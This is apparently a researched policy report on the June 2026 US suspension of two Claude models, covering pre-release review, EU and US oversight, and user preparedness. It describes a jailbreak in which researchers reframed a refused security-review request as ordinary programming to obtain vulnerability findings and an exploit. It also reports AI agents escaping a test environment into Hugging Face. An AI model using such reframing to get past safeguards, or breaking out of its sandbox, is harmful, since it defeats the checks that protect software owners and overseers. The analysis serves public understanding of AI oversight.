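Testing the safeguards as well as the model is useful because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but pose different risks. Anthropic promised testers early access, but did not say how many days they would get or promise to delay a release if they found a problem. It can also decide for itself which jailbreaks are "significant" enough to report.

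Anthropic said the rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all leading developers. Until then, a company that submits its models for testing may release them later than a competitor that doesn't.

### The European Commission's power to restrict models

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a written procedure for dealing with a dangerous model. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and require access to it, to check compliance or investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.

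The Commission can first hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers in them legally binding. It must give reasons for its decisions and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can act faster in urgent cases. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

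Despite these powers, a developer can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval, so a problem may still be discovered only after customers depend on the model. The main difference from the United States is that the developer knows in advance which law applies, what the Commission can demand and how to object. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, while the US framework has no process for reporting incidents publicly.

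### The White House accord and the position in December

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists their commitments: internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding.

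The accord relies on companies to check themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. The Associated Press noted that companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance.

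On 16 October, federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance advises developers to restrict agents' network access, plan how to shut them down, and resume work only when senior leaders accept the risk. It also asks developers to report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

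CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to a timetable at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for preventing models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the same date. None of these steps requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model.

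### The case for and against review before release

A review before release can find problems while they are still easy to fix, because customers have not yet built the model into their products and a delay does not break anything they rely on. The government learned of the Fable 5 bypass after the model went on sale, and its response cut off every customer. Government testers may also know about threats and vulnerable systems that a company cannot learn about.

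The UK AI Security Institute found a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic judged the risk acceptable. Three days after the launch, the US government reacted drastically to a different bypass. More testing alone might not have prevented that disagreement. Anthropic and the government would also have needed to agree beforehand on how serious a jailbreak must be to delay a release.

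Delay is the most obvious drawback. Sol reached the public 13 days after its preview began, a short wait for most customers, but OpenAI argued that limiting access keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems as well as from attackers. The June order could make this worse, because the 30-day review comes before trusted partners receive the model. If a foreign or open model with similar abilities is close behind, the review leaves defenders less time to use the new model before attackers have an equivalent.

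Selective access also allows favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government would not reveal its criteria, its trusted partners or the reasoning behind its decisions. Many smaller developers were not invited to the August meetings, and Semafor noted that they might have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. There is no public evidence that officials have rejected a customer or delayed a model for political reasons, but the secrecy would make such a decision hard to detect.

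The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But it could publish the definition of a covered model, the deadline for a decision, the rules for choosing partners and a way to appeal without making the tests easier to pass.

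## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The controls lasted 18 days. The administration said Anthropic had refused to deal with a serious jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor and that officials had given it almost no evidence. Most of the dates are well established, but the seriousness of the bypass is harder to judge because few outsiders have read the report that started the dispute.

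### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected. A Reuters report carried in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release. Any approval must have been informal, because the review framework that President Trump had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet.

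On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share a report that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself. Amazon would not discuss the conversations. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have started the exchange.

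Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the company received the order. The earlier events of that Friday are known only through unnamed sources.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its report with officials | Unnamed sources, to Axios |
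| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An unnamed official, to Axios |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 | The department's second letter |
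| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | The department's third letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

According to Axios, the 90-minute deadline was given in the 1 pm phone call and expired nearly three hours before the written order arrived. In some later accounts, the deadline came with the written order instead. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

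### The order and its legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

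Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transfer that the order covered:

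- sending the model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's ordinary online portal. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

He relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence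 users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick asserted this risk without giving facts to support it. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services would use the models, while a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) said that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible because Reuters was describing the legal finding and Bloomberg was describing the lack of an explanation for it.

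Section 744.22 fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for finding a risk, but says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. On 18 June, four members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need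 one. His answer explains how the bureau handles these letters in general, but it does not settle whether the emerging-technology provision has requirements of its own.

### How a rule about nationality stopped everyone

Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office worked with the weights of Mythos 5, the law could treat that as an export to Canada. Green-card holders are not foreign persons under the rule, so they were unaffected, but employees on temporary visas could not work with the models without a licence. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

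Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify its customers' nationality in real time. An employer can check the immigration status of its staff, but Anthropic had no equivalent information about its customers. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreign nationals live in the United States, and a credit card or email address does not show citizenship.

Business customers made it harder for Anthropic to comply selectively. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company may connect a model to internal tools or automated agents that many employees use. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each person whose request reached the model through a customer's software.

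Even a careful identity check would have left the company at legal risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million foreign nationals tried to use Fable 5 and the check wrongly admitted one in 1,000. It would let in 50,000 people, and on the government's reading of the law, each admission would be an unlicensed export. A company facing criminal penalties might therefore prefer to close the service.

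Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all in organisations that Anthropic had approved, so sorting them would have been easier. The government later exempted named organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual users.

Officials had asked Anthropic that afternoon to take both models down completely, and the shutdown met that request. It is unclear whether Lutnick chose the scope of the order to get that result.

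### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order is legally weakest in its treatment of ordinary use. A person who chats with Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the weights, the source code or the design. The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, so the government needed to show that answering a prompt releases the model.

Past policy is evidence against treating remote access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not a release. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that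 power.

The government could argue that access might transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this with its models. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

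Rozenshtein suggests another possible legal basis. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might meet that definition. This could justify controlling dangerous answers, but it is a poor reason to block a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless the safeguards are so weak that any user could get dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on how weak the safeguards are, which is disputed.

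Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible when he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, called the legal basis novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

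### What Amazon's researchers found

Fable 5 refused when the Amazon researchers asked directly for a security review, but it found flaws in software when they presented the work as ordinary programming. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the researchers' report after Anthropic sent it to her and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs.

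Anthropic's description of the report changed slightly. On 12 June, the company said it had seen the technique used to find a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is more serious because Anthropic's policy lists building exploits among the high-risk uses its classifiers should block.

Anthropic then tested other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the technique gave an attacker almost no extra help with the code in the report.

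This evidence is limited because a test easy enough for every model to pass cannot show how much better the strongest model is. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, had done far better than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox exercise, and the evidence leaves open the important question of whether the same technique would have unlocked that extra ability in Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it gave no results from trying the technique on hard targets.

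Moussouris argued that the researchers had made the kind of request defenders make every day, and that the result was not a bypass. She is right that defenders need this help, but a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can use the same finding. Fable 5 had also refused the direct request, so the researchers did get past a safeguard, although Anthropic had deliberately set that safeguard to block some harmless work.

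### The administration's account

David Sacks gave the administration's fullest early explanation in a post on X the day after the order. He co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers and had previously been the administration's AI czar. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, "Dario refused" (NewKerala, 2026). Sacks considered the request reasonable and was surprised that Anthropic had not cooperated. Tom's Hardware reported that he wanted the government to lift the restriction once the company had patched the flaw.

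Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, arguing that a company that had warned Mythos was dangerous could hardly dismiss a jailbreak of the same technology. Others made a similar point on the night of the shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had made the government's legal case for it by describing its product as a munition. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who says the government invented the danger, but it overlooks that a jailbreak of a dangerous model is serious only if it unlocks the dangerous abilities.

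Unnamed officials described the order as a last resort after hours of talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Kessler's testimony in July is the clearest on-record explanation of the order from the responsible department. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of CAISI, the department's testing center.

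This is compatible with the press accounts if Amazon's call prompted the evaluation. Less than a day passed between the call and the letter, which left little time for new testing. But government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so officials may have had earlier results. They have not published the evaluation.

### Anthropic's account and what others confirmed

Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. It had obtained a report it believed was the basis for the order and checked the results against other models. The company complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

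Sacks said officials asked Anthropic that Friday to fix the models or withdraw them, while an Anthropic source said they demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic could not have trained a new classifier in an afternoon, so a request for either amounted in practice to a request to take the models down. Both models were still running when the letter arrived. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while it examined the report. Whether it should have done so depends on what officials told it, and the accounts differ most on that point. An official described hours of discussion early that day, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning of a security threat.

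The table shows how much support the main claims have from outside the side that makes them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| The order covered all foreign nationals | Both sides | The published letter |
| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks and unnamed officials | Partial: the models were still running when the order came |
| Officials gave 90 minutes and no details | Sources close to Anthropic | Partial: the later letter also gave no details |
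| The bypass produced only routine defensive work | Anthropic | Moussouris, who received the report from Anthropic |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | Moussouris, in general terms |
| A group linked to China had used the bypass | Unnamed sources, to Semafor | None; Anthropic says officials never raised it |
| Government testers think highly of the safeguards | Anthropic | Indirect: Lutnick's later letters |

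On 14 June, cybersecurity leaders sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people signed it, including some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe. According to Moussouris, who also signed, her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. The letter therefore shows that many professionals wanted the models back, but it cannot confirm what the researchers found.

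The claim about China could matter most to the government's case because it bears directly on the risk of diversion that Lutnick cited. But Semafor did not learn how officials came to suspect this. A separate Semafor report, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), said the government was also worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would apply to Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos, not to a jailbreak of Fable 5.

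Politics may also have influenced the decision. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls, while Sacks denied any link with the earlier dispute.

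An official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that no other model on the market had passed the level of danger that Mythos had set. A week later, Trump said in an interview that the company had "behaved very responsibly" since the order, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Hostility may have made officials quicker to act, but the available evidence does not show that it caused the order.

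### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides held talks almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The department would no longer require a licence for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Semafor reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

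Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models. They could examine a list of 100 institutions, but Fable 5 was for anyone, so its return depended on whether its safeguards worked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls by letter on 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter, which cites commitments from Anthropic much like those the company announced the same day. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but Lutnick gave no criteria for either case.

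Both later letters went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, instead of Amodei. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides negotiated around the bad relations between Amodei and the administration, but the letters may have gone to Brown simply because he had led the talks.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, in every country where it operates. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services regained access soon afterwards. Although the government had lifted the controls on both models, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and said it was still coordinating with officials on access for its other partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the formal licence requirement ended.

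### What the new classifier fixed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, and an attacker might do better by varying the method or by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's claim that the remaining answers are too vague to help an attacker is therefore as important as the blocking rate, because if it is true, repeated attempts gain little.

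The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, and some users complained that the returned model was more restricted in coding, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. DeepLearning.AI discloses in the article that its founder sits on Amazon's board. Moussouris had predicted in June that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The blocking rate suggests that she was too pessimistic about a fix, at least for the exact technique, but the extra false positives support her prediction about defenders.

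The repair may not have made anyone much safer. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. On that evidence, the classifier mostly changed which model supplied the answer. It would remove a substantial danger only if the technique also worked on difficult targets that Fable 5 could break and Opus 4.8 could not. The government may have believed that it did, a reasonable worry given the gap between the two models, but neither side has published a test.

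The repair clearly helped to meet the government's demands. Sacks had said on the second day that the controls should end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and Anthropic developed the classifier in close cooperation with officials. The company accepted more false positives to block behaviour that it described as routine defensive work. Without the order, it would have had little reason to do so as quickly. Officials could still have sincerely wanted a safeguard that blocks what its developer says it blocks, so the condition was not necessarily purely political.

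CAISI's view would help settle the matter. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but its post does not include the center's own wording or results. Spencer Fane repeats Anthropic's claim. The closest statement from the government itself is in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, where he found "appropriate safeguards" in place for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. That judgement concerned approved organisations and did not cover Fable 5's public safeguards.

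If Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion accurately, that opinion helps the company more than the government. Kessler told Congress that CAISI does the department's assessments, so the department's own assessors would be praising the same safeguards that it had treated as inadequate on 12 June. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, or they may have thought the safeguards strong overall but wanted this gap closed.

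In September, Anthropic relaxed the rule at the centre of the dispute by letting Claude Fable 5.1 search for software flaws. This is consistent with its argument that finding flaws was not Fable 5's most dangerous capability. But it is weak evidence that the argument was right in June, because other companies' models had improved by September, so the change added less to what attackers could already do than it would have in June.

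## What a sudden withdrawal costs users, and how to prepare for one

A customer who loses a model without warning has to find out what has stopped working, move the work to another model and check that the results are still good enough. In June 2026, customers had to do this without knowing whether Claude Fable 5 would be gone for a weekend or permanently. There is no known measure of their total losses. The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. A company that had built its work around a model for a year would have much more to lose.

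### The first night

Developers who call a model from their own programs were among the first to notice the withdrawal. In *13th June 2026*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last successful call was at 9:57 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The next call returned an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had received the order more than four and a half hours earlier, but its customers had much less notice. In the table, the time of Anthropic's announcement comes from IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon Web Services (AWS) entry from IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and the Netlify entry from Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

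| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts the suspension on its status page |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models in all regions |
| 12 June, 9:57 pm | Willison's last successful call |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Willison's first failed call |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify, a web hosting company, reports that calls to Fable 5 are failing |

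A developer watching Anthropic's status page had a little over an hour to prepare. Many developers reach models through a gateway and depended on it for news. A gateway is a service that connects one program to several suppliers' models. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, although Fable 5 remained unavailable for another two weeks. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributed the pause to "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and did not mention the government. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* cited the government's directive and said the company did not know "if or when" the model would return.

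That uncertainty was itself a problem for users, because a team decides whether to wait for a model or rebuild without it based on when, or whether, it expects the model back. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* quotes the head of one AI company suggesting that the ban could end within days, but it lasted 18 days.

### Who lost what

Companies with automated work in progress could lose some of that work as well as access to the model. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 now available on AI Gateway* had promoted the model for jobs that run for several days, in which it hands parts of the work to other agents running in parallel. A job started on launch day could still have been running on Friday evening. Its owner would have lost any unsaved work and had to pay to redo it with another model. No count of interrupted jobs is known.

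Security teams lost access to Claude Mythos 5 while they were using it to defend systems. AWS (2026) had offered the model to a small group of customers who already had Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which implies that these teams could go back to the preview. If so, they lost whatever Mythos 5 did better and the time it took to switch.

Security leaders thought the harm would be wider. Their open letter had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy restricts defenders but not attackers, who probably have models almost as powerful. This is a reasonable argument against a long suspension, but it does not measure what any team lost in 18 days.

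Subscribers lost part of what Anthropic had offered them. One subscriber, letsgetspatial, learned of the suspension from an email on Saturday morning (*Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*). Forrester noted at the launch that paid plans would include Fable 5 until 22 June, after which subscribers would pay for it separately. When the model returned, Anthropic included it until 7 July, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that this was less than the original offer. After complaints online, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, according to Android Authority (2026). Counting part days, subscribers had 16 days instead of 14, though the cap applied on most of those days.

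It was less clear whether customers could get refunds. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* relayed a report that Anthropic would give partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. The same site warned that this conflicted with Anthropic's standard terms, which make payments non-refundable, and advised customers to check before cancelling. Customers in the European Economic Area and the UK had a clearer right to a refund, because Anthropic's ordinary rules allow them one within 14 days of purchase, reduced according to use.

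Customers outside the United States lost Fable 5 on the same evening as American customers and got it back on the same day as them. Overseas partners using Mythos 5 waited longer, because the first organisations to get it back were American. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the world's most advanced AI model while British researchers, companies and hospitals were studying or testing it, according to mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026), an Armenian-language round-up of European reactions. Three days is a short time to come to depend on a model, so most of these users were probably still trying it out.

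The worldwide shutdown largely hid a problem for employers of foreign nationals, because while nobody had the models, companies had no need to treat employees differently. The law firm Steptoe warned that, taken to its logical extreme, such an order could make global firms decide which employees may use which tools based on citizenship instead of role. A team that shares one coding assistant would then have to split its work or give up the better model so that everyone could use the same one.

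### Why a year-old model would be different

In June, most customers could return to the model they had used the week before. GitHub removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June but kept Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Few companies had had time to redesign their work around Fable 5.

After a year, many more tasks would depend on the model, including some that nobody remembered setting up. Staff would have tailored their instructions to it, and a bank or hospital might have spent months checking its output before relying on it. The previous model might also be gone. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six models from Copilot on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. This was an ordinary retirement, and GitHub suggested a replacement for each model. But if the government had withdrawn a newer model after that, a company that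 had switched to it from Opus 4.6 could not have switched back in Copilot.

Public services would have particular trouble with a sudden withdrawal. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock* gives the examples of a hospital that uses AI for patient administration and a municipality that uses it to sort applications, neither of which could easily replace an advanced model overnight. If the municipality had cut the staff who used to sort applications, it also could not quickly go back to sorting them by hand.

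### Preparing for a withdrawal

The first job is to list every task that depends on a particular model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect connections as well as direct ones, including internal tools, automated agents and model aliases. An alias is a name such as "latest" that can point to a new model without anyone changing the program. Suppliers belong on the list too, because a software company can start using a new model in its product without its customers noticing. If the list is incomplete, a company may move its main chatbot to another model and discover a week later that an invoice-checking program has been failing every night.

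For each important task, the company then needs a substitute, preferably from another supplier. LLM Gateway suggested two convenient replacements for Fable 5, but both were older Claude models from the same supplier. VPN Central's *Anthropic’s Claude Recovers After 90-Minute Multi-Model Outage* reported that Opus 4.8 and four other Claude models had high error rates for about 90 minutes on 22 June, during the suspension. This disrupted service again for any customer whose only substitute was Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported another fault across several models the next day.

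Extra demand can also strain the substitute model. IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status history lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm on 12 June, four minutes after Willison's access ended. Traffic moving from Fable 5 may have caused them, but the history doesn't include a cause, and similar errors had affected Opus 4.8 earlier that week.

The company should test the substitute on the same tasks before it has to switch. It can save a few hundred real requests with staff-approved answers, run the requests through both models, and compare accuracy, speed and cost. It also needs to check whether its client contracts, data rules or regulators allow the second model at all. An untested substitute can fail without producing an error. It might, for example, write dates in a different format, so that the next program files records under the wrong month. The company should repeat the tests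 when a suspended model comes back, because Fable 5 returned under the same name with a classifier that blocked ordinary coding requests more often.

Programs should switch to the substitute automatically when a supplier withdraws a model. Many programs respond to an error by waiting and trying again, which works for a brief overload but not for a suspension. The error code usually shows the difference. Willison's failed call returned 404 ("not found") and LLM Gateway returned 410 ("gone"), while a temporary fault more often returns a code such as 503. A program that retries after every error may run all night without producing the report staff expected in the morning. Long jobs should also save their progress regularly, in a form that another model can pick up.

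A gateway can switch between models by working through an ordered list. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, gives an example that tries Fable 5, then Opus 4.8, then Claude Sonnet 5. The example was meant to handle requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. To protect against losing a supplier, the list would also need a model from another company. The gateway is also a single point of failure, so a company with critical work may want a direct connection to at least one supplier.

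Prompts and data should be easy to move. That means keeping copies of instructions, test cases, past conversations and uploaded files outside the supplier's service, and naming the model in one settings file instead of in dozens of programs. In June, Anthropic's website and API kept running, so customers could still reach their saved work. An order against a whole company might cut off that access, and a team that had kept its only copy of a project's history with the supplier would have to reconstruct it from memory.

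Contracts often offer little protection against a sudden withdrawal. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the UK law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation. A customer can't negotiate a promise to disobey a government order, but it can ask for prompt notice, a refund of prepaid fees, the right to leave after a set number of days, and time to retrieve its data. It should also check what it has promised its own clients, because it could owe them compensation for a missed deadline while its AI provider owes it nothing.

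Finally, a company should know which of its staff an export rule would cover. The US deemed-export rule applies based on citizenship and permanent residence, regardless of office address. Greenberg Traurig recommended mapping which users and business units could access the controlled models, including through shared tools, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it. If a company gets a licence for its American staff only, but a contractor on a temporary visa can still send requests through the team's coding assistant, the company may break the rule unintentionally. Employment and privacy law also limit how an employer may collect and use information about citizenship and residence status, so it is better to take legal advice before an order arrives.

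### What a substitute is worth

A company can estimate how much to spend on a substitute by comparing its expected losses with and without one. Let p be the yearly chance of a suspension, d its length in days, L the daily loss without a substitute and S the daily loss with one. The substitute is then worth up to

p × d × (L − S)

a year. The figures in this example are invented. A company sees a 10% yearly chance of an 18-day suspension, which would cost it $20,000 a day without a substitute and $4,000 a day with one.

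| | Without a substitute | With a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per day | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss in an 18-day suspension | $360,000 | $72,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $36,000 | $7,200 |

The difference is $28,800 a year, which has to cover the cost of setting up the substitute, testing it and keeping it ready.

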